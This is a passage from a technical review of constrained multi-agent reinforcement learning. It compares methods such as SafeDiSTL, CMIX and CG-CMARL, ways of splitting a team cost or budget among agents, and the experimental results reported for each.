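| Transport, 1 obstacle: safe success (%) | 8.8 ± 4.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 7.0 ± 3.7 | 35.6 ± 9.6 |
| Transport, 2 obstacles: safe success (%) | 2.5 ± 1.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 4.5 ± 0.9 | 16.2 ± 11.0 |
| Transport, 3 obstacles: safe success (%) | 1.0 ± 0.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 2.2 ± 1.0 | 3.5 ± 2.3 |
| Navigation: safe success (%) | 0.8 ± 1.0 | 4.4 ± 2.0 | 32.8 ± 8.6 | 43.9 ± 4.4 |
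| Traffic: completed trips (% of MAPPO) | 100.0 ± 1.2 | 47.6 ± 0.7 | 42.5 ± 1.6 | 71.4 ± 6.6 |
| Traffic: time above the limit (% of MAPPO) | 100.0 ± 1.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.9 ± 2.3 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

SafeDiSTL has the highest safe-success rate in every transport and navigation test. In traffic, it completes 50 per cent more trips than MACPO and 68 per cent more than MAPPO-Lagrangian, while all three nearly eliminate overloads. The advantage is clearest with one obstacle, where 84 per cent of the episodes in which it reached the goal were also safe, compared with 21 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian. With three obstacles, the gap between these two methods is only about 1.3 times its standard error.

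In the transport task, MACPO never reached the goal. Even with one obstacle, it kept the package clear in only 9.1 per cent of episodes, slightly less often than the unconstrained MAPPO.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of apportioning the cost. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian used an ordinary per-step cost and a separate policy network for each agent. SafeDiSTL used the running-maximum cost and one network shared by all agents, so the network could learn from every agent's experience. SafeDiSTL also had access to the simulator's gradients, which the other methods do not use.

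### MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on other tasks

Two other groups reran MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 2026, which helps to show whether their poor results are specific to these tasks. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, and Patel and Truong both used simulated walking robots with a speed limit. Every agent received the same team cost, and the budget was 25 per episode. The table gives the mean reward after 1 and 10 million steps from Shmueli and Shperberg, and after 3 million from Patel and Truong. (The first group averaged over training episodes and the second over separate evaluation episodes, so the columns aren't strictly comparable.)

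| Task | MACPO: 1M | MACPO: 3M | MACPO: 10M | MAPPO-Lagrangian: 1M | MAPPO-Lagrangian: 3M | MAPPO-Lagrangian: 10M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2x4 | 268 | 378 | 798 | 439 | 1,038 | 1,580 |
| Ant 4x2 | 374 | 459 | 1,287 | 562 | 1,253 | 1,866 |
| HalfCheetah 2x3 | 207 | 657 | 1,374 | 791 | 1,882 | 1,141 |

All of these runs had a mean cost within the budget, but MACPO learned slowly. Shmueli and Shperberg attribute the near-zero costs at 1 million steps to policies that had not yet learned to move. Their method, which trains agents mostly inside a learned simulator, earned 2.8 to 12 times as much reward as these two with the same number of real interactions. It also assigns every agent the full team cost, so broadcasting that cost can't be the only reason for the slow learning.

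MAPPO-Lagrangian was overcautious. Its mean cost after 3 million steps was between 1 and 2 on the three tasks, so it left more than 90 per cent of the budget unused. The settings that Patel and Truong list may explain this. The multiplier starts at 0.78 with a step size of 0.00001, so each update lowers it by only 0.00025 even when none of the budget is used. The multiplier would need about 3,000 such updates to reach zero.

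MACPO came closest to its budget on a HalfCheetah with six agents, where its final cost was 25.3. Six agents using the same slack could have exceeded the budget by much more, so the trust region probably kept each agent's step small.

None of the five methods that Patel and Truong tested met the budget on the two harder versions of a task in which ant-like robots move to separate goals. MAPPO-Lagrangian's final costs were 56 and 76, and MACPO's were 76 and 59. In StarCraft battles with a limit on casualties, Shmueli and Shperberg found that MAPPO-Lagrangian met 8 of 12 nonzero limits after 5 million steps, and MACPO met 5.

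### Equal weights with the same cost

Zheng and colleagues tested the apportioning by running a version with equal weights. Because of the factor N, equal weights broadcast the whole increment to every agent. This version also uses the running-maximum cost and a single policy network, so it is the closest comparison available. The table gives percentages of episodes.

| Task | Equal weights: goal reached | Equal weights: limit kept | Equal weights: both | SafeDiSTL: goal reached | SafeDiSTL: limit kept | SafeDiSTL: both |
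|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, 1 obstacle | 0.5 | 74.4 | 0.2 | 42.2 | 82.0 | 35.6 |
| Transport, 2 obstacles | 0.7 | 61.8 | 0.2 | 23.8 | 55.4 | 16.2 |
| Transport, 3 obstacles | 0.0 | 62.2 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Navigation | 54.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 71.9 | 54.7 | 43.9 |

With one obstacle, apportioning improved every measure. With three, it raised safe success from 0 to 3.5 per cent but lowered the share of episodes that stayed within the limit from 62.2 to 17.4 per cent. Robots with equal weights earned about half as much reward and never delivered the package, so much of their safety probably came from not pushing it very far. Equal weights would still be better for a warehouse where a collision is much worse than a late delivery.

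In navigation, the geometry suggests why apportioning helps. The constraint depends on the longest link in the network that connects the agents, and at any moment only the two agents at its ends can shorten it. If the violation is equally sensitive to both of their actions and unaffected by the other two agents, apportioning gives each of the pair twice the penalty that a broadcast would. It gives the other two no penalty, which removes noise for them.

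The doubled penalty coefficient may matter as much as the better targeting. With equal weights, the navigation agents broke the limit in 97 per cent of episodes while reaching the goal about as often as MAPPO, which suggests that the coefficient was too low to change their behaviour. In transport, the robots behaved as if it were too high. Shmueli and Shperberg produced both kinds of failure in a StarCraft battle by fixing the coefficient in advance. With no penalty, the agents won 63 per cent of battles with a cost of 5.28. With a coefficient of 1, they won 97 per cent with a cost of 1.75, and with a coefficient of 5 they avoided combat and never won.

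In other variants too, the results depend heavily on how the multiplier adapts. When Zheng and colleagues switched its updates to Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, safe success with equal weights and one obstacle rose from 0.2 to 5.6 per cent. In navigation with equal weights and a per-step cost, the same switch cut the share of episodes that kept the limit from 90.4 to 12.0 per cent. All of these variants use equal weights, so they don't show whether SafeDiSTL is just as sensitive. Running both rules over a range of fixed multipliers would separate the effect of the weights from that of a badly adjusted multiplier. Even so, no equal-weight variant exceeded 5.6 per cent safe success in transport or 12.0 per cent in navigation, so the weights probably account for a good part of the gain.

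In traffic, equal weights did better, retaining 78.6 per cent of MAPPO's completed trips against 71.4 per cent for SafeDiSTL. The gap is about 2.6 times its standard error. Time above the limit was similarly small for both, at 0.5 per cent of MAPPO's with equal weights and 0.3 per cent with SafeDiSTL.

This fits the earlier result that unequal weights usually lead a common-reward team away from its best policy. A vehicle takes up the same room in the centre whichever region it comes from. But a region that can release more vehicles for the same change in its control setting has a higher sensitivity, so SafeDiSTL multiplies its cost incentive by more. Busy regions may then hold back vehicles that the centre has room for.

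## Learning a team cost as a combination of smaller parts

SafeDiSTL gets each agent's share of a violation from the simulator's gradients. An algorithm can also learn the shares from data. It predicts the team's future cost with a combination of small functions, each depending on one or a few agents, and adjusts them until the combination matches the costs the team incurs.

Researchers first used this approach for rewards. Value-decomposition networks (VDN), which Peter Sunehag and colleagues published in 2018, write the expected total reward after a joint action as a sum:

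Q(s, a) = Q_1(o_1, a_1) + … + Q_n(o_n, a_n)

Only the team's reward appears in the training data. Each agent affects only its own term, Q_i, so the total is highest when every agent picks the action that maximizes its Q_i. For three buildings with ten power settings each, this means comparing 30 values instead of 1,000.

Tabish Rashid and colleagues published QMIX in the same year. It replaces the sum with a learned function f(Q_1, …, Q_n; s) that never falls when one of the Q_i rises, so the agents still find the best joint action when each one chooses the action with its own highest Q_i. The function can also use the full state s during training.

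### Local choices with a price on cost

If the reward and the cost are both sums, so is the penalised value:

Q_R − λQ_C = Σ_i (Q_R^i − λQ_C^i)

Each agent can then choose its actions alone, and Q_C^i is its apportioned cost. The rule is cost-conserving to the extent that the fit is accurate. The data don't fully determine the split, since adding 5 to one agent's function and subtracting 5 from another's leaves the total unchanged. Such a shift doesn't matter when a multiplier is used, because it doesn't change how any agent ranks its actions.

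Monotonic mixtures are less convenient because an agent's best action can depend on what the other agents do. In the earlier tank example, the cost is 1 if at least one of the two pumps runs, which is a monotonic mixture (the larger of two individual costs). Suppose each running pump adds 0.6 to the reward and the multiplier is 1. The penalised value is then 0.2 if both pumps run, −0.4 if one does and 0 if neither does. Pump 1 should run only if pump 2 runs, so a score for pump 1 alone can't determine whether it should run. Training one monotonic mixture directly on the penalised reward also fails, because it can't rank "on" above "off" for pump 1 when pump 2 runs and below it when pump 2 is off.

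An exact monotonic mixture requires each agent to rank its own actions the same way whatever the other agents do. Weighted sums meet this condition if the reward and the cost use the same non-negative weights. If the weights differ, an agent needs their ratio to rank its actions, and that ratio may depend on things the agent can't observe.

### CMIX and the tightest requirement

*CMIX* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2021) extended QMIX to constraints without using a multiplier. It handles average constraints, which are budgets on an expected total, and peak constraints, which must hold at every step. Whenever the team breaks a peak constraint, CMIX subtracts a large constant from the reward and from the signal for every average constraint. It then turns the reward into one more constraint, which requires the expected return to reach a target δ. During training, δ follows the team's current return.

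Each requirement has a margin, the amount by which the team exceeds it, and CMIX looks for the policy that maximises the smallest margin. Each agent learns one value per requirement, and a monotonic mixture combines the agents' values for a requirement into the team's margin for that requirement. Each agent chooses the action probabilities that maximise the smallest of its own values.

That local rule can differ from the team's. Take two agents whose values simply add up:

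| Action | Reward margin | Cost margin |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 works | 4 | −2 |
| Agent 2 saves energy | −2 | 4 |
| Either agent idles | 0 | 0 |

If agent 1 works and agent 2 saves, both team margins are 2. But each agent's own smallest value is then −2, compared with 0 if it idles. Under the local rule, both agents therefore idle, and the team's smallest margin is 0 instead of 2. The rule leads each agent to try to meet every requirement by itself, although the requirements apply to the team.

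Here the way the learned values are split between the agents does matter. Subtracting 3 from agent 1's reward values and adding 3 to its cost values, then doing the reverse for agent 2, leaves every team margin unchanged. But each agent now gets a value of 1 on both requirements if it works or saves, and −3 on one of them if it idles, so both agents act.

CMIX encourages such a split with a "gap loss", the squared difference between the team's smallest margin and the mixture of the agents' smallest values. When both agents act, this loss is 36 under the first split and 0 under the second. The training data must include cases where both agents act, because the first split has a loss of 0 if the agents only ever idle.

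Liu and colleagues tested a version with a separate mixture for each requirement (CMIX-M) and one with a single shared mixture (CMIX-S). In a grid game, agents had to get past moving blockers without entering traps, while keeping the average cost per agent per step to at most 0.3. Only CMIX-M met the cost limit. CMIX-S and a constrained form of independent Q-learning slightly exceeded it. All three methods almost always avoided the traps.

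In a second test, 30 to 60 vehicles chose between a direct link to a base station and a relay through another vehicle. Only the two CMIX versions kept the average latency within its limit of 60. CMIX-S earned more reward than CMIX-M, which has more parameters to train. A larger weight on the gap loss helped CMIX-S in this task but hurt CMIX-M.

These 2021 comparisons include no Lagrangian method, so they don't show whether maximising the smallest margin works better than a shared multiplier. *DePAint* (2023) addressed peak and average constraints with a decentralised algorithm.

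### Counting interchangeable agents

In a large population, the cost often depends on the number and types of agents in each place, not on which individual agents they are. *Constrained multiagent reinforcement learning for large agent population* (Ling, Singh and colleagues, 2022) formulates the constrained problem for this case and shows that standard Lagrangian methods perform poorly because they don't identify the agents that contribute most to a violation.

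In a shipping example, 100 vessels are spread over 20 zones. One zone is a strait with room for 10 vessels but has 12, and the team cost is the excess of 2. Broadcasting the team cost gives every vessel a cost of 2. Writing the cost as a function of the 20 zone counts shows that removing any one vessel from the strait would lower the cost by 1, while removing one from another zone would not change it. The algorithm needs one marginal cost per zone, however many vessels there are.

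Ling and colleagues developed fictitious MARL (multi-agent reinforcement learning) for this credit problem. In tests on maritime traffic management and vehicular network routing, it reduced constraint violations and needed far fewer samples than the best earlier methods.

Interchangeable agents also receive identical signals, so they can all respond in the same way. If all 12 vessels leave the strait when only two need to, they correct the excess six times over. A randomised policy avoids this by having each vessel leave with probability 1/6. Two leave on average, but the standard deviation is 1.3, or 65 per cent of the required cut. With 1,200 vessels and room for 1,000, an average of 200 leave and the standard deviation is 13, or about 6 per cent of the required cut.

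Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2024) prove a more general result of this kind in *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)*. They approximate the individual agents with a distribution over states and actions, and show that the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. With 100 times as many agents, the bound is one tenth as large.

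Counts don't suit every team. Zheng and colleagues point out that their shared constraints, such as the payload's clearance, can depend on the agents' exact geometry.

### A cost for each pair

CG-CMARL, the coordination-graph method that Amaya-Corredor and colleagues published in 2026, learns costs for pairs of agents. The team cost is

c(s, a) = Σ c_ik(s_i, s_k, a_i, a_k)

where the sum runs over all pairs. Collisions fit this form exactly. Each agent takes the full cost of every pair it belongs to into account, so a robot that alone backs out of a collision saves 1, as it should. The pair costs add up to the team cost, and the method never divides them further between the two members. It thereby avoids the conflict between charges that add up and charges that give the right incentives.

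The agents can no longer choose separately, because a pair's cost depends on both actions. They coordinate through Max-Sum, a message-passing procedure. At the tank, pump 1's message contains the best penalised value the pair can reach for each of pump 1's actions: 0.2 if it runs (with pump 2 running too) and 0 if it stays off. Pump 1 therefore runs, and pump 2 does too, by the same calculation. In a larger team, each message also includes what an agent's other pairs could gain or lose, and the agents exchange messages for ten rounds.

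Max-Sum finds the best joint action if the links between agents form a tree. A team in which every pair is linked has loops, so the result is approximate. For ten agents with 25 actions each, Max-Sum takes about 280,000 operations per step, while a full search would cover 9.5 × 10^13 joint actions. Unlike VDN and QMIX, Max-Sum requires agents to communicate at every step.

One neural network estimates reward and cost separately for all pairs. The agents use the multiplier only when choosing actions, so a designer can change it after training. But the cost estimate is calculated as if the agents will choose purely for reward from the next step on. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues argue that this makes the estimate cautious, since the real agents avoid more collisions than purely reward-seeking agents would. They also acknowledge that their convergence guarantees don't strictly apply to the policy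 the agents follow.

During training, each agent i keeps a local multiplier:

λ_i ← clip(λ_i + η(c_i − d), 0, λ_max)

where c_i is the average number of agents colliding with agent i per step, and d is the limit. The algorithm then averages the multipliers, so all pairs face the same price. Averaging makes sense only for a shared limit. In their separate work on buildings, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues left each building's multiplier for its own unmet demand out of the averaging.

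Each collision counts for both agents, so the average of the c_i is 2/N times the number of colliding pairs. The choice of the limit d should account for this factor. With ten agents, a limit of 0.1 would permit an average of one colliding pair every two steps. The convergence proof equates the average of the c_i with the team cost, omitting the factor 2/N.

The omission doesn't matter in the experiments, where d is zero. But when d is zero, a local multiplier can only rise or stay the same, because c_i is never negative. For the evaluation, the researchers replaced the learned multiplier with fixed values between 0 and 10, so the experiments test the learned cost function but not whether the multipliers can keep a team within a budget.

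### The navigation test

Teams of 3, 4, 6 and 10 agents had to cover as many landmarks as they had agents, without overlapping. The table gives the number of overlapping pairs per 1,000 steps, followed by the percentage of landmarks covered at the end. The MAPPO-Lagrangian results come from the setting with the fewest overlaps.

| Agents | CG-CMARL, λ = 0 | CG-CMARL, λ = 0.2 | CG-CMARL, λ = 2 | MAPPO-Lagrangian |
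|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5; 47.6% | 3.7; 46.2% | 3.0; 8.3% | 6.7; 10.0% |
| 4 | 24.3; 37.5% | 13.7; 38.5% | 7.0; 16.5% | 12.2; 8.0% |
| 6 | 41.3; 33.3% | 42.8; 33.9% | 17.2; 22.4% | 18.8; 4.5% |
| 10 | 122.3; 27.1% | 107.4; 27.6% | 34.3; 12.2% | 24.7; 12.6% |

The learned costs influence behaviour. Raising the multiplier from 0 to 2 cut overlaps by 45 to 72 per cent, although coverage also fell. For three and four agents, a multiplier of 0.2 removed at least a third of the overlaps with almost no loss of coverage.

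Most of the advantage over other methods has a different source. At λ = 0 the agents ignore the cost function when they act, yet three agents still covered 47.6 per cent of the landmarks, about twice the best rival's 24.2 per cent. Better reward signals and message passing probably account for much of that. (The paper's text mentions coverage of 70 to 82 per cent for three agents, but its tables contain nothing above 47.6.)

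With ten agents, MAPPO-Lagrangian had fewer overlaps and slightly higher coverage than CG-CMARL at λ = 2, so Amaya-Corredor and colleagues' claim that CG-CMARL dominates all the baselines isn't quite right. But each result averages only two seeds, and the published spread implies that the two MAPPO-Lagrangian runs covered about 4 and 21 per cent.

At λ = 1, the chance that a given pair of agents overlaps stayed between 0.11 and 0.19 per cent for all team sizes. The paper presents this as evidence that safety does not decline as teams grow, but the agents were also smaller in larger teams. With ten agents, the area in which two of them overlap was 2.5 times smaller than with four.

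### When it takes three agents to cause the cost

Pairs can't represent every cost. Imagine a bridge that carries two robots but collapses under three, with a cost of 1 for a collapse and 0 otherwise. If the training data contains all eight combinations of crossing and waiting equally often, the best least-squares fits are

individual terms: −1/4 + 1/4 Σ x_i

pairwise terms: 1/8 − 1/4 Σ x_i + 1/2 Σ x_i x_k

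where x_i is 1 if robot i crosses and 0 if it waits.

| Robots on the bridge | True cost | Individual terms | Pairwise terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

With individual terms, each robot that crosses adds 0.25 to the estimated cost, whatever the others do. That is too high for the first two robots and 0.75 too low for the third. If each crossing earns a reward of 0.3, all three robots cross when the multiplier is below 1.2, and none crosses when it is above 1.2. No multiplier makes the robots prefer the best arrangement, in which two cross.

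Pairwise terms do better. They credit the first robot with 0.25 and charge the second 0.25 and the third 0.75. With a reward of 0.3 per crossing and a multiplier of 1, two robots cross. If the reward is 0.8, the third robot also crosses, because its reward exceeds the 0.75 charge, whereas the true cost of 1 would have kept it off. If the reward is 0.2, only one robot crosses, although a second could do so safely.

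The errors grow when accidents are rare. If each robot is on the bridge a tenth of the time, independently of the others, all three are on it once in 1,000 steps, and the fit gives that case little weight. The predicted cost of a collapse is then 0.028 with individual terms, which is 97 per cent too low, and 0.271 with pairwise terms, which is 73 per cent too low.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues suggest adding terms for groups of three, which raises the number of joint actions per group from 625 to 15,625. A function of counts can represent the bridge exactly, since it only needs to assign a cost of 1 to a count of three, but it requires the robots to be interchangeable. A monotonic mixture can also represent the collapse cost exactly, but it can't represent the penalised value, because whether a robot should cross depends on how many others do.

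### What the error bound covers

The theory behind CG-CMARL bounds the difference between the learned value of a joint action, Q̂, and its true optimal value, Q*:

max |Q̂ − Q*| ≤ β/(1 − γ) + ε_MS/(1 − γ) + O(1/√m) + ε_NN

The first term, which contains the structural error β, is the error from using a sum over pairs. The last three terms are the errors from imperfect message passing, a finite number m of samples and the limits of the neural network.

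Part of β comes from agents that belong to several pairs. Suppose robot 2 can help either robot 1 or robot 3 at the next step, and helping is worth 1. Each pair learns its value as if robot 2 will help that pair, so the two values add up to 2γ, although the team can get only γ. Costs that need three agents also add to β. The bound divides β by 1 − γ, which multiplies it by 100 at γ = 0.99. The pairwise fit of the bridge is off by at most 0.125 per step, so the bound can reach 12.5 for a total cost that can't exceed 100.

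The bound rests on three assumptions. First, each agent's next state must depend only on its own state and action, which excludes robots that push the same payload. Second, the reward and the cost must be sums over the groups in the graph. Third, some policy must keep the cost strictly below its limit. The navigation test satisfies the first assumption, since overlapping agents pass through each other. The collision cost satisfies the second, but according to the paper's appendix, the pairs' coverage rewards don't add up to the team's reward when there are three or more agents. The third can't hold when the limit is zero, because no policy has fewer than zero collisions.

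A small error in Q̂ also doesn't ensure that the team stays within its budget. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues separately bound the total violation over K episodes, and this bound grows in proportion to √K. However, the printed formula for the total violation sums max(0, limit − cost), which measures unused budget instead of violations and is always zero when the limit is zero.

The theory relies on the single-agent result that the duality gap is zero to show that the best multiplier leads to the best policy. But the problem it addresses allows only independent policies, and the earlier two-robot example has a positive gap even though it meets all three assumptions. Message passing alone wouldn't close that gap, because the robots would still need a shared random choice.

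## Splitting a team budget into individual limits

Broadcasting, responsibility shares, SafeDiSTL and the learned cost functions all keep a single limit on the team. A designer can instead divide the budget into a separate limit for each agent. The better these limits match what each agent needs, the less reward the team loses.

### When the team cost is a sum

Suppose the team cost is the sum of the agents' individual costs, as it is for energy or money. (The next section deals with costs that are not sums.) The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even if the agents affect one another, so

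J_C(π) = J_C^1(π) + … + J_C^n(π)

Let the individual limits d_1, …, d_n add up to no more than the team budget d. If every agent keeps its own limit, then

J_C(π) ≤ d_1 + … + d_n ≤ d

and the team keeps its limit too.

A team can stay within its budget even when one agent exceeds its individual limit. For example, if a team budget of 4 is split into two individual limits of 2, costs of 3 and 1 satisfy the team budget, but the first agent exceeds its limit.

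Individual limits don't reduce the team's best achievable reward if each agent's limit equals its cost under the best joint policy. Let π* be the best joint policy under the team limit d, and set each d_i to J_C^i(π*). These limits add up to J_C(π*), which is at most d, and π* satisfies all of them. Any other policy that satisfies them also satisfies the team limit, so it can't earn more reward than π*. However, a designer rarely knows the values of J_C^i(π*) before training.

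### An equal split with unequal needs

Suppose three buildings share an energy budget of 12 kWh a day, and each gains comfort from energy at a rate that falls as it uses more:

| Building | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kWh, worth 5 per kWh | 4 kWh, worth 3 per kWh |
| B | 2 kWh, worth 4 per kWh | 4 kWh, worth 1 per kWh |
| C | 4 kWh, worth 2 per kWh | none |

Under the team limit, the best policy uses the 12 most valuable kilowatt-hours. An equal split gives each building 4 kWh:

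| Constraint | Use by A, B, C (kWh) | Reward from A, B, C | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 kWh for the team | 10, 2, 0 | 42, 8, 0 | 50 |
| 4 kWh for each building | 4, 4, 4 | 20, 10, 8 | 38 |

The equal split rules out the best policy, because A would use 10 kWh and its limit is 4 kWh. The team loses 12 points of reward, or 24 per cent, and saves no energy.

### Allocating by value

To avoid this loss, a planner can work out what each agent would do with more budget. *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Boutilier and Lu, 2016) does this for online advertising. Each internet user is modelled as a separate decision process, in which advertisements can move the user towards a purchase. The users don't influence one another, but the advertiser has one budget for all of them.

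The method first computes V(s, b), the most value the advertiser can expect from a user in state s when spending an average of b on that user. An extra unit of budget is never worth more than the one before it, because the advertiser can randomise. If spending 6 brings in 30, for example, then spending 6 on a third of such users and nothing on the rest brings in 10 per user at an average spend of 2. A greedy rule can therefore find the best split by starting everyone at the lowest budget and repeatedly giving the next block to whoever gains the most per unit. For the buildings, it would allocate A's first block, B's first block and then A's second, which uses up the 12 kWh.

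Boutilier and Lu compared this rule with equal division for 1,000 simulated customers at different stages of interest. Equal division lost 7 to 11 per cent of the value, depending on the budget. In a larger model built from a real advertiser's contact data, it lost 5 to 6 per cent.

### A common price

The multipliers on the individual limits show which agents should get more of the budget. When each building's limit is 4 kWh, one more kilowatt-hour would raise building A's reward by 5, and one less would lower B's by only 1. Moving one kilowatt-hour from B to A therefore raises the total reward by 4. At the best split, no such move helps, so all agents whose limits could be either raised or lowered have the same multiplier.

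A common price produces this split without individual limits. If energy costs between 2 and 3 points per kWh, A buys 10 kWh, B buys 2 and C buys none. But if the budget is 11 kWh, the price must be exactly 3. A then does equally well with any amount from 6 to 10 kWh, so the price alone doesn't ensure that A uses the 9 kWh left after B's 2.

The survey by de Nijs and colleagues describes column generation, a planning method that resolves such ties. Each agent computes its best policy at the current price. A linear program then finds the best mixture of all the policies so far that meets the team limit on average, and its solution also supplies the next price. These steps repeat until the price stops changing. With 11 kWh, A would choose its 6 kWh policy a quarter of the time and its 10 kWh policy otherwise. The agents can compute their policies in parallel, which makes the method more practical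 for large teams than solving one big program.

Dolgov and Durfee, in *Optimal Resource Allocation and Policy Formulation in Loosely-Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, choose the split and the policies together in a single optimisation. Wei, Yu and Neely (2018), in *Online Learning in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, let each process decide alone, using a multiplier computed from past information. They prove that the total violation over T steps grows at most in proportion to √T, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero.

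Allocation by value assumes that agents interact only through the budget. If building A's heating also warmed building B, the value of energy to B would depend on A's policy, and a planner couldn't compute the two value curves separately.

### Average limits and strict limits

An individual limit can apply in every run or only on average, and this choice can matter more than how the budget is split. De Nijs and colleagues call an allocation deterministic if an agent can never use more than its share, and stochastic if it stays within its share only on average. A hard limit on the team requires a deterministic allocation, unless the agents can coordinate while they act.

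Boutilier and Lu's experiments show how much value strict shares can lose. In one test, all 1,000 customers started in the same state, so the best shares were equal. The table gives the value under three ways of applying them. In the strict version, the advertiser chose each action for a customer using only what remained of that customer's share.

| Total budget | Shares hold on average | Strict share per customer | New split at every step |
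|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,210 | 4,106 | 8,579 |
| 2,000 | 10,905 | 4,429 | 11,019 |
| 5,000 | 15,692 | 5,270 | 15,658 |
| 10,000 | 18,110 | 6,329 | 17,942 |

Strict shares lost between half and two thirds of the value because they cut off spending on customers just as it became worthwhile. No better initial split was possible, since the customers' needs diverged later by chance. With a budget of 10 per customer, spending on a single customer had a standard deviation of about 15, and a third of customers cost more than 10.

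Total spending is much steadier. If the customers are independent, its standard deviation is about 480, less than 5 per cent of the budget of 10,000. Even so, with average limits the advertiser overspent in 13 of 30 simulated runs, once by 11.7 per cent.

The last column shows a compromise based on a mechanism from *Solving Very Large Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, by Meuleau, Hauskrecht and colleagues. After every step, the advertiser checks how much money remains and divides it again. This kept all 100 runs within the budget with almost no loss of value, but in the model from real data it lowered the value by 10 to 12 per cent. Strict shares hardly lowered the value there, probably because advertising had little effect on what customers did.

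Revising limits during operation also requires communication. De Nijs and colleagues point out that a local power cut can disable the network a smart grid would need for this. Limits fixed in advance work without a network, but the designer has to choose them before knowing which agents will need the resource. One agent may then be unable to use its share while another runs short. If the team limit applies to each hour's total instead of the whole day's, every hour needs its own split or price.

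Two later methods address the risk of exceeding the budget. De Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs*, bound the probability of a violation with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its average. De Nijs and Stuckey (2020), in *Risk-Aware Conditional Replanning for Globally Constrained Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, replan only when the risk of a violation becomes too high. This took less computation than naive replanning and could earn more reward.

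### Learning the limits: wireless offloading

A team can also learn its agents' individual limits. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks* (Fox, De Pellegrini and Altman, 2025) studies battery-powered devices that share a server. At each step, a device can wait, process its data itself, or offload the work to the server. Offloading is attractive for a device that does it alone, but if n devices offload together, each incurs a congestion penalty g(n).

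Each device i has a limit θ_i on how often it may offload in the long run. The devices share the whole list of limits, which Fox and colleagues call the shared constraint vector, and they otherwise learn separately. The method works at three speeds:

1. Each device improves its policy for the current limits and its current multiplier λ_i.
2. Less often, it updates λ_i in the usual way, with θ_i as the budget.
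3. Least often, all devices revise the vector of limits.

To learn without observing the others, each device assumes that they use their limits in full. It replaces the actual congestion penalty with g(1 + Σ θ_j), where the sum covers all the other devices. If they do use their full limits, this gives the correct average when g is linear, but it can be far off when g is curved. Suppose g(n) = (n − 1)² and each of 19 other devices offloads independently a tenth of the time. The formula gives 1.9² = 3.61, but the true average is 5.32, so the device underestimates the penalty for offloading.

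The third step compares two effects of raising θ_i. Device i gains at a rate proportional to λ_i, its own multiplier. The other devices lose through extra congestion, at the rate

Σ θ_j g′(1 + Σ θ_k)

where the outer sum covers every device j except i, and the inner sum covers every device k except j. Take ten devices with limits of 0.1 and the linear penalty g(n) = n − 1. The loss to the others is then 9 × 0.1 = 0.9. If device i would gain 1.5, its limit should rise, and if it would gain 0.5, its limit should fall. Each device can estimate what it contributes to this calculation from three evaluations of its own performance, however many devices there are.

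Under this rule, each device's multiplier should match the congestion it causes, whereas dividing a fixed budget requires the same multiplier for every device. The rule does not cap the sum of the limits, so a designer with a fixed team budget would have to add that cap.

Fox and colleagues tested the method in small simulated systems, with 15 runs on randomly generated environments. They started the limits at zero and revised them five times. The method beat independent Q-learning, in which devices learn without any coordination, at every team size. Independent learners offloaded so often that in larger systems they did worse than devices that never offloaded. MAPPO was competitive for small teams but fell behind as teams grew. With ten devices, it needed about six times as much training to reach a similar result.

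These results suggest that learned limits can coordinate a team with very little communication. They provide less evidence about whether the limits should be unequal, because the devices in the main experiments were fairly similar. Fox and colleagues also didn't compare the method with a common price or with fixed equal limits.

### Team limits against equal limits

Aydeniz and colleagues compared the two kinds of constraint most directly. One version of their algorithm limited the team's cost, and the other gave each agent an equal share of that limit. Both versions also rewarded agents for reaching observations they had rarely seen, to keep them exploring under the constraint. They ran every method ten times on each task.

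In the first group of tasks, teams of 6, 8 or 10 rovers had to observe points of interest while limiting collisions. A point counted only if enough rovers (three or four in these tests) observed it together. The team limits ranged from 20 to 75. Both versions earned about as much reward as unconstrained MAPPO, at roughly half the cost. As the number of rovers increased, the team limit performed better than equal limits.

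The second group of tasks had three cooperating agents and one opponent, again with collisions as the cost. When the agents had to reach a landmark while deceiving the opponent, all methods ended with similar rewards, but the team version learned faster than the equal-limits version. In the other two tasks, the two versions did not differ significantly. The short 2025 conference paper, also by Aydeniz and colleagues, reports two tasks of this kind, and the team version did better in one of them.

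The exploration bonus alone can't explain the gap between the two versions, because both had it. It probably explains much of their lead over the older constrained method. In a test with six rovers and individual limits, agents with the bonus earned far more reward than agents without it.

But the two versions differed in more than their thresholds. The team version also had a single multiplier and a joint cost critic, and that critic may have predicted costs better than the other version's local critics. No experiment combined a team limit with ordinary exploration, so the results do not rule out that the bonus helps one version more than the other.

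Unequal needs are a doubtful explanation for the rover results. The rovers had the same abilities and shared network weights, so they may have needed similar shares of the budget under the best policy. If so, equal limits would have ruled out few good policies.

The way the experiments count collisions may matter more. The paper defines both team and individual costs as 0 or 1 per step. If two rovers collide and both receive a cost, the individual costs add up to 2 while the team cost is 1. Equal individual limits that add up to the team's limit would then be at least twice as strict. If the experiments instead summed the individual costs to get the team cost, the totals would match, but the paper doesn't specify whether they did. A fairer test would use the same joint critic and counting method for both versions, and run each with and without the bonus.

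Aydeniz and colleagues ran only the team version on the simulated walking robots because they consider the two formulations equivalent when the agents share one body. The formulations are equivalent only if each agent keeps the full limit rather than an equal share of it.

### When only the average counts

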